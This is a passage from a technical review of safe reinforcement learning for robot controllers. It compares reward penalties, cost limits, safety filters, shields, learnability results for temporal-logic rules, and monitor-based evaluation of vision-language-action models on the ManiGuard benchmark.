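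### Penalties and ended episodes

Meng and colleagues split a formula into timed goals and invariants, and keep a flag for each invariant that records whether the robot has broken it. The robot receives a penalty at every step while a flag is set. Without discounting, a violation at step 10 of a 100-step run leads to about nine times the total penalty of one at step 91, and breaking the same invariant again adds no further penalty.

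Ending the episode at a violation removes all later rewards, which is a punishment only if those rewards are positive. With a reward like Li and Belta's, a robot that stays 0.8 m from its goal for 100 steps collects −80. A robot that enters the forbidden region and ends the episode at the first step collects about −1, so it scores much higher. The final penalty that Li and colleagues used in 2019 corrects this if it is large enough.

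In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that ending episodes at violations stopped their simulated drones from learning unless something corrected the drones' actions. The rewards were positive, so the cause must have been different. The runs may have ended too soon for the drones to practise the rest of the route.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process separates cost from reward. Each step has a cost c, for example 1 if the robot breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The controller has to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit L:

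E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] < L

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less and keeps the sum finite. It can also let late violations stay within the limit. With γ = 0.99, one violation at step 200 counts as 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so a limit of 0.2 on the sum would allow it in every run. A violation at step 500 counts as less than 0.01.

Even without the discount, the limit applies to an average over runs, so a limit of 0.1 allows a one-step violation in almost one run in ten. Training with such methods can also be difficult. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried a popular one, constrained policy optimization, on their drone tasks, it did not converge.

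### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

Manganaris and colleagues limit the worst safety value in a run instead of a sum of costs. Their method works as follows:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton and reads off a safety condition and a list of goals for each automaton state.
2. One neural network estimates how much reward will follow each action. Another estimates the worst safety value that will follow, where the safety value is the robustness of the condition now in force.
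3. The controller rejects every action whose estimated worst value is not above zero. It picks the action with the highest estimated reward from the rest, or the safest action if none is left.
4. During training, the robot takes a random action about one step in ten, whatever the safety estimate.
5. The software stores each run and uses it to update both networks. It also relabels stored runs as if the place where the robot ended up had been the goal, so that failed runs help the robot learn to reach places.

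The safety network learns to match this target, where v is the present safety value and Q is the estimate for the next state:

target = γ_c × min(v, Q) + (1 − γ_c) × v

If the safety discount γ_c were 1, the target would be the smaller of the present value and the worst later one. A lower γ_c gives more weight to the present. Suppose the safety value is 0.3 at every step until a violation of −0.2 occurs n steps from now. Working backwards from the violation, the estimate is

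0.3 − 0.5 × γ_cⁿ

Manganaris and colleagues raise γ_c during training from 0.8 to at most 0.98. With γ_c at 0.8, the estimate is negative only one or two steps before a violation, compared with up to 25 steps at 0.98. Twenty-five steps is enough if the robot can still turn away in that time, but a heavy robot moving fast might need more.

### Results in simulation and on an arm

The main tests used three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. Manganaris and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. The reward-machine one ends the episode when the automaton enters a trap state. The logical-options one trains a separate controller for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step. The table gives success rates averaged over the three robots.

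| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| One goal, always avoiding a region | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Repeated loop, always avoiding a region | 74% | 0% | 0% |

The logical-options results are more informative. That method did well until the task included a region to avoid, so the penalty probably failed, at least at this size. The reward-machine method mostly failed even without a safety rule, so its results are weak evidence about ending episodes.

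Success also depended on chance in training. On the fourth task, the point robot's success rate averaged 60 per cent across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. That is the largest deviation possible for five runs with this average, so three of the trained controllers must have succeeded in every test and the other two in none.

Manganaris and colleagues then replaced their worst-value constraint with a limit on summed costs. Success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of the four limits they tried. Removing the relabelling of failed runs also reduced success, from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent over all tasks except the loop. Some of the advantage over the two baselines may therefore come from relabelling, which has little to do with safety.

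They also trained a controller for a UR5e, a six-joint arm, to reach three points in a storage cabinet in a fixed order without entering the wall or the table. The controller moved the end of the arm in one of six directions at each step. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 17 per cent.

The same controller ran successfully on a physical UR5e without further training, though Manganaris and colleagues do not report the number of runs. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the controller chose its actions from the state of the simulation. The test therefore shows that a real arm can carry out the learned movements, but not that the controller can handle sensor errors or a moved cabinet.

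### What the constraint and the theorem guarantee

The constraint limits an average over runs, so it allows some runs to violate the invariant. For example, if the worst value is 0.2 in 90 per cent of runs and −0.5 in the rest, the mean is 0.13 and the controller meets the constraint.

A designer could limit the violation rate by scoring each run +1 if it stays safe and −1 if it does not. If a fraction p of runs is unsafe, the mean score is 1 − 2p, so requiring a mean above 0.98 keeps p below 1 per cent. The method's default threshold of zero would allow p to be almost 50 per cent.

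Randomness also makes the safety estimate too optimistic. Suppose the present safety value is 0.1, and chance will later decide whether the worst value after this step is 0.6 or −0.2, with equal probability. The estimate for the next state is the average, 0.2. With γ_c = 1, the target is the smaller of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.1, so the controller accepts the action. But the worst value of the whole run, including the present step, is 0.1 or −0.2 with equal probability. Its mean is −0.05, so the action violates the constraint that the estimate is meant to enforce. Neither problem arises if every action has only one possible outcome and the robot always starts in the same state.

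Manganaris and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards and safety values are bounded.
- The algorithm updates its estimates for every action in every state infinitely often.
- Every state has at least one action that passes the safety test.
- The safety estimates adjust faster than the reward estimates, and both adjust faster than γ_c, which approaches 1.

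According to the theorem, both estimates then converge with probability 1 to their correct values, which gives the best controller that meets the constraint. But the last step of the proof equates the limit of the safety estimate with the expected worst value, and the example shows that the two can differ when outcomes are random.

The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments, which used neural networks, continuous states and a γ_c of at most 0.98. It doesn't guarantee safety during training either, because it requires updating every action infinitely often, including the actions that cause violations.

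### Controllers trained behind a filter

Correcting actions during training avoids most of these violations, but the controller may come to depend on the corrections. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a plane without hitting obstacles or walls. Their filter was a control barrier function. In some versions they also added a penalty to the reward whenever the controller's own action broke the barrier condition, which grew with the size of the correction. They tested each version in 1,000 random layouts:

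| Used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was turned off, the robot trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection, probably because heading for an obstacle had never led to a collision in training. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter, but turning the filter off still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

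The penalty seems to account for almost all the improvement without the filter, since 92.7 and 91.9 per cent are too close to distinguish in 1,000 trials. Training with both helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, with 91.7 per cent success against 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters more on a physical robot.

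Yang and colleagues then used both to train a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, and ran it on hardware without a filter. The robot climbed stairs and walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. They argue that noisy position estimates make a filter hard to use on a real robot. They give no success rate for these runs, so the effect of removing the filter is unclear.

The size of the penalty matters too. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained simulated drones to fly a figure-eight that went slightly beyond the permitted space. Their filter planned 20 steps ahead. As the penalty, they subtracted a multiple of the filter's squared correction from the reward. The highest possible total reward was 250.

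| Training | Total reward with filter | Total reward without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

A penalty weight of 1 worked best with the filter on, but that controller was almost useless without it. With a weight of 10, the average reward was the same with the filter on or off, though results varied much more with it off. Reward is also a poor guide to safety here. No controller broke the limits with the filter on, but every controller did with it off, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

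Each controller flew a real Crazyflie drone five times, again with the filter on. The controller with weight 1 averaged 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for one trained with a penalty for violations and 264 for one trained with no filter or penalty. Training behind the filter was therefore only slightly better than a well-chosen violation penalty on this task.

The filter may make fewer corrections as training goes on, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports for a drifting car. This is not a reason to remove it, because the remaining corrections may be the ones that prevent a crash.

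The controller's dependence on the filter does less harm if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a sufficiently permissive filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, provided the same filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter after training, and its controllers learn to avoid unnecessary corrections because these interfere with the task.

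*FAITH* (2026) likewise trains the controller through a filter and adds no safety term to the task reward. But its filter is itself learned, and as the controller becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of danger for the filter to learn from. The method therefore stores earlier unsafe and near-unsafe steps and keeps training the filter on them.

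## What can be guaranteed while the robot is learning

A filter that learns from unsafe steps cannot prevent the first of them. A barrier or shield that engineers build beforehand can, even while the controller's actions are still nearly random, as long as these premises hold:

1. The predicate captures the hazard, so nothing harmful happens in a state where it is true.
2. The software perceives the state correctly.
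3. The motion model predicts the next state to within a known error, and the filter allows for that error.
4. The run starts in the safe set.
5. Every state in the safe set has a permitted action, meaning one that keeps the robot in the set even if the model is off by the full known error.
6. Nothing harmful happens between samples.
7. The facts in the knowledge base are true.

The proof is the same induction over steps as for a control barrier function. The robot starts in the safe set, and each permitted action leads to another state in the set. The predicate is therefore true at every step, and nothing harmful happens at or between steps.

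This proof does not depend on the learned controller, which can propose any action because the filter carries out only permitted ones. Goodall and Belardinelli call the safety proof for their recovery shield "policy-agnostic" for the same reason. The guarantee is equally strong throughout training, but it holds only if every premise of the proof is true.

| Premise | What can happen without it | Possible reply |
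|---|---|---|
| Predicate captures the hazard | The grip force stays under its limit and still crushes the sausage | Test the threshold by experiment |
| State perceived correctly | The camera places the grill 7 cm from its true position, so an arm that keeps 5 cm away from the wrong place can hit the real grill | Widen the margin by the largest sensor error |
| Motion model right within a known error | Tracking errors push the gripper across the boundary | Add the error to the required distance, or learn a better model |
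| Start in the safe set | The filter has to bring the robot back, possibly too late | Start at rest in a position that someone has checked |
| A permitted action exists | The optimiser has no solution when a hand approaches faster than the arm can retreat | Compute a controlled-invariant set, or keep an approved stop ready |
| Nothing happens between samples | The arm dips towards the grill and back between two readings | Widen the margin according to the arm's top speed |
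| Facts are true | A stuck switch produces a reading that the automaton has no edge for | Monitor the facts and stop when one fails |

Several of these guarantees depend on a number that may not exist, such as the largest sensor error. Suppose the errors in a distance sensor follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 mm. If only errors that overstate the clearance matter, a margin of 15 mm covers 99.87 per cent of readings. Over 500 independent readings, the chance that at least one error exceeds the margin is still 49 per cent. A margin of 23 mm reduces this to about 0.1 per cent, but no margin reduces it to zero. With such a sensor, we can guarantee only that a run satisfies the invariant with high probability, not that every run does.

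Starting a single run in the safe set is easy, since an arm at rest in its home position is usually safe. But training takes thousands of runs, and the arm has to be brought back after each one. A simulator can do this instantly, but a physical robot has to move the arm back, and the filter has to stay on during that movement as it does during any other.

### Two worlds with one fatal action

Each premise depends on something people know before the robot moves. Every learner, however cautious, needs some knowledge of this kind, and two imaginary worlds are enough to prove it.

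A robot arm stands right next to a wall and has two commands, + and −. In world A, + drives it into the wall and − moves it away. In world B, someone has swapped the motor's wires, so the effects are reversed. The worlds are otherwise identical, so the sensors show the same thing in both before the arm moves. The arm must carry out one of the commands.

Let r be the probability that the learner picks + first. The learner has the same information in both worlds, so r is the same in both. The probability of a collision is r in world A and 1 − r in world B. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the first action has at least an even chance of causing a collision. If there are n commands and only one is safe, the same argument with n worlds shows that the chance of a collision is at least 1 − 1/n in at least one of them, or 90 per cent for ten commands.

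Experience with other arms doesn't solve this problem. If 999 out of 1,000 earlier arms had normal wiring, a sensible learner picks − and is almost always right. It still crashes every time in world B, because the prior knowledge it gained from the earlier arms is wrong there.

The argument fails if the arm doesn't have to act, or if it can safely find out which world it is in. An arm that is allowed to stand still can satisfy the invariant by never moving, but it then learns nothing. An arm that is 10 mm from the wall and moves at most 1 mm per step can try the + command once and see which way it goes. But someone has to know that standing still is harmless, or that a step never exceeds 1 mm. This is far less knowledge than a full motion model requires, and many methods for safe learning similarly start from a known safe state and a limit on how quickly things can change.

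Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) make the same point in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* about tuning a controller's settings on a real machine, where every trial has to be safe. They write that no algorithm can succeed without additional assumptions. The most common assumption is that some settings are known to be safe from the start.

### Why "always" cannot be learned from a fixed number of trials

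Even if accidents during training do no harm, as in a simulator, and only the finished controller matters, no algorithm can guarantee learning an unbounded "always" requirement to a stated accuracy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*.

Their standard is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In every finite Markov decision process, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a controller whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable. The number of sampled transitions may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

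The theorem states that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any trajectory determine whether the trajectory satisfies it. "p now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. G p is not, because a trajectory can satisfy p for a million steps and violate it at the next one. "Eventually p" is not finitary either.

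A kitchen version of their counterexample shows why. A pan hangs on a hook with a stiff catch, and at each step the arm must push the catch left or right. Each push has a small probability p of moving the catch and otherwise changes nothing. In world A, moving the catch left locks the pan in place permanently and moving it right drops the pan, while in world B the directions are reversed. The requirement is G ¬fallen.

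A controller that always pushes in the locking direction is certain to satisfy the requirement, while one that always pushes the other way drops the pan with probability 1 because the catch eventually moves. If a controller mixes the two directions, its probabilities of keeping the pan up in the two worlds add up to 1. So no controller can keep the pan up with probability at least 1 − ε in both worlds if ε is below one half.

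The learner has no information about which world it is in until it sees the catch move. The probability that the catch has not moved after N pushes is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the learner can only guess. In at least one of the worlds it then fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, this is 230 pushes if p is 1 per cent, 2,302 if p is 0.1 per cent, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Each number is finite, but p is unknown. If a designer fixes N at a million in advance, a catch that moves once in ten million pushes will probably not have moved by then, and the learner picks the wrong direction at least 45 per cent of the time in one of the worlds.

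Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on a problem of this type, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed far more samples as p fell. Since p is unknown in practice, nobody can tell from the sample count alone whether training has gone on long enough.

### What makes it learnable again

The usual remedies either add an assumption about the world or ask for less.

Suppose the horizon is finite, so that the pan only has to stay up for 500 steps, and a 1 per cent chance of dropping it is acceptable. Then 150,000 pushes are enough, whatever p is. If p is below 0.00002, even pushing in the wrong direction drops the pan in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, so either direction is acceptable. If p is larger, there is a chance of about 95 per cent or more that the catch has moved at least once, which identifies the right direction.

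If every transition that can happen has a known minimum probability of 0.1 per cent, 3,000 pushes reveal the direction with 95 per cent probability. The guarantee can still say "always", with no time limit, but somebody has to justify the minimum. That seems hard to do for a part that wears out or a cable that occasionally snags.

Some algorithms have a guarantee if the designer knows the settling time, which is how long the process takes to reach its long-run behaviour. For the pan, the designer must know roughly how many pushes it takes until the pan is either locked or on the floor.

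**A discounted objective.** Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in a follow-up paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous. This means that for every ε there is a number H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. A discounted sum of rewards has this property. With a discount of 0.99, everything after the first 459 steps carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight. G p lacks this property, since two trajectories can be identical for a million steps and still score 1 and 0.

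Discounting makes the objective learnable precisely because late violations hardly count, so the guarantee says little about the pan after step 459.

One can also keep the objective and accept a weaker guarantee. An algorithm can report the smallest tolerance ε it could certify after a given amount of training, but Yang and colleagues point out that this may be ε = 1, which guarantees nothing.

The theorem is a worst-case result about all finite worlds, so a particular arm may still learn to avoid a grill that it hits often in simulation. It also doesn't contradict the convergence theorem for Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, which holds only in the limit. The theorem doesn't affect shields, because a shield doesn't have to learn which actions are dangerous. If a designer knows which direction drops the pan, the shield blocks movement in that direction.

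When a recovery shield has to learn the risks, it needs an assumption that rules out the catch. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the risk of any action that is too risky becomes apparent within a fixed, finite number of steps. Their examples are a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake and a submarine that runs out of oxygen. The assumption is reasonable for most collisions but less so for slow hazards. If the catch moves once in a million pushes and the threshold is 0.01 per cent, the risk of pushing the wrong way reaches the threshold only after about 100 steps, and it takes longer if the catch moves less often.

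### Learning the motion model with error bounds

An arm's designers usually know its dynamics approximately, so a natural reply to an unknown motion model is to learn only what is missing. Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write the robot's motion as

rate of change of s = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)

Here f and g are known and d is an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. They estimate d with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to noisy measurements and also reports how uncertain it is. For each state s it gives an estimate u(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near states the robot has visited and larger elsewhere. A control barrier function then has to hold for every disturbance within k standard deviations of the estimate:

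|d(s) − u(s)| ≤ k σ(s)

For example, suppose the gripper is 10 cm from a forbidden box, and the barrier condition allows it to approach at no more than 20 cm/s. A cable drags the gripper towards the box at an unknown speed, which the Gaussian process estimates as 2 cm/s. With k = 2, the commands that the filter permits depend on how uncertain this estimate is:

| Standard deviation | Largest drag allowed for | Fastest permitted command towards the box |
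|---|---|---|
| 10 cm/s (hardly any data) | 22 cm/s | none: the gripper must retreat at 2 cm/s |
| 1 cm/s | 4 cm/s | 16 cm/s |
| 0.2 cm/s (plenty of data) | 2.4 cm/s | 17.6 cm/s |

The robot therefore starts cautiously and gains freedom as it collects data. But a second box behind the gripper may make the retreat in the first row impossible. In such cases Cai and Vasile, like Yüksel and colleagues, relax the barrier condition, so the robot is guaranteed only to stay within a larger set of states than the designer asked for.

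Under their theorem, the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of quantities in the state. If δ is 1 per cent, this lower bound is 96 per cent for the four numbers that describe a cart balancing a pole. For the 14 joint positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm, the bound is only 87 per cent, so δ has to be smaller.

The error bound has to hold with this probability at all the states the robot visits at once. If it held with 96 per cent probability at each state separately and independently, it would almost certainly fail somewhere in a 500-step run. Cai and Vasile write the bound for a state s and then apply it to whole runs. That requires a version that holds for all states at once, which Fiedler and colleagues spell out for the similar algorithms they examine.

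Cai and Vasile tested the method in simulation on a cart with a pole, a pendulum, a car-like robot and a Mars rover. The parameters of the first three models were wrong by 25 to 40 per cent. They report that the barrier kept the robots safe during training. The barrier also lengthened training for the rover's repeating tour of ten sites from 22.7 to 40.4 hours.

The car tests went beyond the theorem because the wrong parameters included the factor that converts an acceleration command into actual acceleration. The resulting error grows with the command, whereas d in the theorem depends only on the state. The method still worked, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't explain why.

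### What the bounds themselves assume

The number k determines how much error the filter allows for, and a valid k depends on how irregular the unknown function can be. Irregularity is usually measured by the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions associated with the Gaussian process's kernel. The kernel is a formula for how strongly the values at two states should be related. Roughly, a function with sharp bends has a large norm if the kernel is suited to smooth functions. Cai and Vasile assume that the norm of d is bounded, but calculating a valid k also requires a numerical value for the bound.

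Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently cannot derive this number from what they normally know about a machine. They studied SafeOpt, a popular family of algorithms for safe tuning, and found that implementations generally replace the proper factor with a constant, usually 2. This substitution removes the theoretical guarantees. They also showed in numerical experiments that the true function can leave the supposed bounds even in fairly benign cases.

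Choosing a very large norm bound as a precaution doesn't work well either. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the algorithm can get stuck because the error bounds become so wide that no new setting counts as safe.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to rely on a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the result can change when a setting changes by one unit. Suppose an arm moving at 0.5 m/s stops 30 mm short of a wall, with a measurement error of at most 5 mm, so the clearance is at least 25 mm. If each extra 0.1 m/s reduces the clearance by at most 10 mm, the arm can safely move at up to 0.75 m/s. The bound has a physical meaning, so an engineer can estimate it from the brakes or from a detailed simulation. But if the estimate is wrong and each extra 0.1 m/s actually reduces the clearance by 20 mm, the arm could hit the wall at 0.75 m/s.

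*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. Its algorithm instead over-estimates the norm from the data and comes with a safety proof. The user no longer has to guess the norm, but some assumptions are still necessary. As in the two-world argument with the swapped wires, two functions can agree at every measured point while one of them has a narrow dip in between, so no finite set of measurements can rule out the dip by itself.

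Newer methods keep the error bounds but use them differently. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires that the robot always be able to return to a known safe set, though it need not do so. It proves that the robot learns its dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time and stays safe throughout with high probability. The experiments used models of racing cars and drones.

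*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many complete motion models from the Gaussian process and enforces the safety constraints in all of them. With enough draws, there is a high probability that at least one is close to the true motion everywhere. The proof can require a very large number of draws. Far fewer were enough to obtain safe controllers in practice, but only experiments support the safety of those controllers.

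A recovery shield can also use a learned model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes the designer already has a simple backup controller that can hold the robot in a region around a resting point. For an arm, this might mean holding still near its home position. The learned controller may leave the region as long as the model predicts, with a small enough risk of error, that the backup could bring the robot back safely within a set number of steps.

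Each step again gets a share of a total risk budget ε. To cover an endless run, the shares have to shrink, and Goodall and Belardinelli give a suitable sequence in *RECREG*:

εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

With ε at 1 per cent, the first step is allowed a risk of 0.6 per cent, but the hundredth is allowed only 0.00006 per cent. An unbounded "always" is therefore possible in theory, but the shield becomes stricter the longer the robot runs.

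The guarantee also depends on the model being calibrated, so that its stated uncertainty covers its actual errors. The assumption that the backup keeps the robot in its region whatever the sensor noise looks too strong as written, because the noise follows a bell curve and so can be arbitrarily large. Few backup controllers could cope with that, so in practice the designer has to assume a limit on the noise.

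### What each method needs and promises

| Method | Needed beforehand | Promise during training | Promise after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | A reward function | None | None |
| Limit on expected cost | A cost for violations and a limit | None in general | Average cost within the limit, if training finds a controller that meets it |
| Control barrier function | A motion model with a known error, a start in the safe set, and a permitted action in every safe state | Every run satisfies the invariant | The same, while the filter stays on |
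| Barrier with a learned motion model | The known part of the model, a valid bound on how irregular the rest is, and the other conditions for a barrier | A run satisfies the invariant with a chosen probability | The same, while the filter stays on |
| Shield | A finite model that includes every possible outcome, or an approved stop and limits on how people move | Every run satisfies the safety requirement | The same, while the shield stays on |
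| Learned recovery, known transition probabilities | The probabilities, and a backup that is safe enough from every starting state | A run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε from the first step | The same, while the shield stays on |
| Learned recovery, unknown transition probabilities | A number of steps within which danger shows itself, and a safe enough backup | None at first; with high confidence after enough trials of every action in every state | A run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, if the risk estimates are accurate enough |

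## Checking the invariant in simulation and on hardware

Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions that may be false for a particular robot, so engineers also run the finished controller and check its behavior. In a simulator, software can read the exact state and check every step of thousands of runs. A physical robot allows far fewer runs and nobody knows its exact state, but it is subject to errors the simulator leaves out.

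### From a formula to a monitor

Peng and colleagues compile their monitors from LTLf formulas before the robot's first action. Take their rule that a container must stay on the table until its lid is on, joined with a ban on dropping it:

(on table W lid on) ∧ G ¬dropped

To compile a formula, the software splits each operator into a condition on the present step and a requirement on the rest of the run:

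- G p requires p now, and G p again from the next step if there is one.
- p W q requires either q now, or p now and p W q again from the next step if there is one.

At each step, the software fills in the current truth values and keeps whatever remains to be satisfied. Each distinct remainder becomes a state of the automaton. The ordering clause has three states: waiting (the whole clause remains), released (the lid has been on, so nothing remains) and violated (no continuation can satisfy the clause). The clause G ¬dropped needs only two. Peng and colleagues build a separate automaton for each clause, so the monitor can report which clause the robot broke.

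Suppose the arm lifts the container too early, puts it back and then fits the lid:

| Step | What happens | On table | Lid on | Dropped | Ordering clause | G ¬dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arm at rest | yes | no | no | waiting | no violation |
| 1 | Gripper closes on the container | yes | no | no | waiting | no violation |
| 2 | Arm lifts the container | no | no | no | violated | no violation |
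| 3 | Arm puts it back | yes | no | no | violated | no violation |
| 4 | Arm fits the lid | yes | yes | no | violated | no violation |

The monitor reports the violation at step 2. The robot reaches the required state at step 4, so a check of the final state alone would have missed the violation. The monitor never stops the robot, so the run continues after step 2. This lets Peng and colleagues record for every run both whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a rule.

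### Searching for a violation

A monitor can only judge the runs it receives, and a rare violation may not occur in any of them. Falsification is a search for a run that breaks the rule. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the problem for signal temporal logic. Given a simulator M and a formula φ, the task is to find an initial state x₀ and an input signal u for which the trajectory violates φ. The usual method is to minimise the robustness:

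minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over x₀ and u

Any negative value is a counterexample. In the paper's example, the vehicle always starts at rest, so the search covers only how the throttle and brake change over time. Such searches often limit the number of unknowns by choosing input values at a few evenly spaced times and joining them with straight lines.

A learned controller chooses the robot arm's commands, so the search has to vary the surroundings instead, such as where the objects stand. Suppose the arm must stay more than 5 cm from the grill while it fetches a plate. With the plate 0, 10 and 20 cm from its usual place, the smallest margins beyond this limit are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.9 cm. A true-or-false monitor reports no violation in any of these runs, but the margin shrinks as the plate moves further, so the search tries 30 cm next and finds a violation, with a margin of −0.6 cm. If only one position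 in a thousand led to a violation, random testing would need a thousand runs on average to find one.

The search needs a margin that changes gradually. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a predicate that records only whether a light is on. Its robustness is the same in every state where the light is off, so a robot that barely misses the switch scores the same as one that moves away from it. The paper is about guiding a robot towards a goal, but a search for violations has the same difficulty. For example, to search for spills above Peng and colleagues' 15 per cent threshold, a tester should use 15 minus the percentage spilled, which distinguishes a run that loses 14 per cent from one that loses nothing.

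A failed search does not prove that the controller is safe, because the optimiser may have got stuck where small changes bring no improvement while a violation exists elsewhere. Manganaris and colleagues therefore place falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees than formal verification in their survey. A successful search shows that a violation is possible in the simulator, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. To estimate that frequency, testers need runs that they did not choose for being dangerous.

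### ManiGuard: the same rules for many models

Peng and colleagues measured such rates for vision-language-action models on 200 household tasks. The tasks belong to six families, all for a single Franka arm at a table:

| Family | Tasks | Job | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | Take an object from among crowded tableware | Topple or drop nothing; in 26 tasks, also spill nothing |
| Cabinet | 35 | Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | Topple or drop neither the object nor the obstacle in the drawer's path |
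| Lid | 30 | Put a lid on a container and move it | Keep it on the table until the lid is on; never drop it |
| Stack | 28 | Take an object out of a stack | Topple or drop nothing |
| Jar | 26 | Close a jar and move it | Keep it on the table until it is closed; never topple or drop it |
| Dusty | 26 | Wipe a container and pour food into it | Never touch or drop the food |

Each task has its original scene and four variants, which gives 1,000 scenarios. Each variant changes only the colour of the main object, the wording of the instruction, the positions of the objects, or the room. The safety formula stays the same. Before each run, the software checks that the scene does not already break a rule.

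Peng and colleagues tested π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA as released. They then fine-tuned these three and a fourth model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, separately for each family. The training set contained 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each task. The software checked every demonstration with the same monitors later used to evaluate the models, and discarded any that failed the task or broke a rule. Each of the seven versions ran three times in every scenario, making 21,000 runs. Further experiments brought the total above 23,000.

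The table gives the results for the original scenes. A run counts as active once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task.

| Model | Active runs | Active runs with a violation | All runs with a violation | Safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as released | 41% | 54% | 22% | 0.3% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 84% | 21% | 18% | 29.8% |
| π0, as released | 56% | 30% | 17% | 0.2% |
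| π0, fine-tuned | 96% | 25% | 24% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33% | 51% | 17% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 89% | 42% | 37% | 7.5% |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 87% | 32% | 28% | 15.5% |

### Why the released models looked safe

The released models broke no rule in 78 to 83 per cent of runs, although they almost never completed a task. Peng and colleagues had not trained any of them on ManiGuard's demonstrations, and in many runs the arm never reached a relevant object. Such a run cannot topple anything or lift an open jar. Since a violation counts only after the robot has touched something,

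violation rate = share of active runs × violation rate among active runs

SmolVLA's overall violation rate rose from 17 per cent (0.33 × 0.51) before fine-tuning to 37 per cent (0.89 × 0.42) afterwards. In one sense, fine-tuning on safe demonstrations had made the model more dangerous, because an arm that reaches for things has more opportunities to knock them over. But a tester who looked only at the overall rate would miss that the model had become safer once it was active.

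Among the fine-tuned models, 6 to 21 per cent of successful runs broke a rule. These shares would be much higher without the Clutter family, which supplied most of the successes and in which no model broke a rule in simulation. In the other five families, 12 of 59 successes broke a rule for π0.5, 30 of 58 for π0, 25 of 33 for GR00T and 12 of 13 for SmolVLA. The overall share therefore depends heavily on how many easy tasks a benchmark contains.

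The monitors also record when each violation happens. SmolVLA and the released models usually broke a rule almost as soon as they touched something, while the stronger fine-tuned models tended to do so later. On the Stack tasks, π0's median violation came 28 per cent of the way from first contact to the end of the run. This suggests that the weak models mostly fail on the approach and the stronger ones while handling the object, so the two groups may need different training data.

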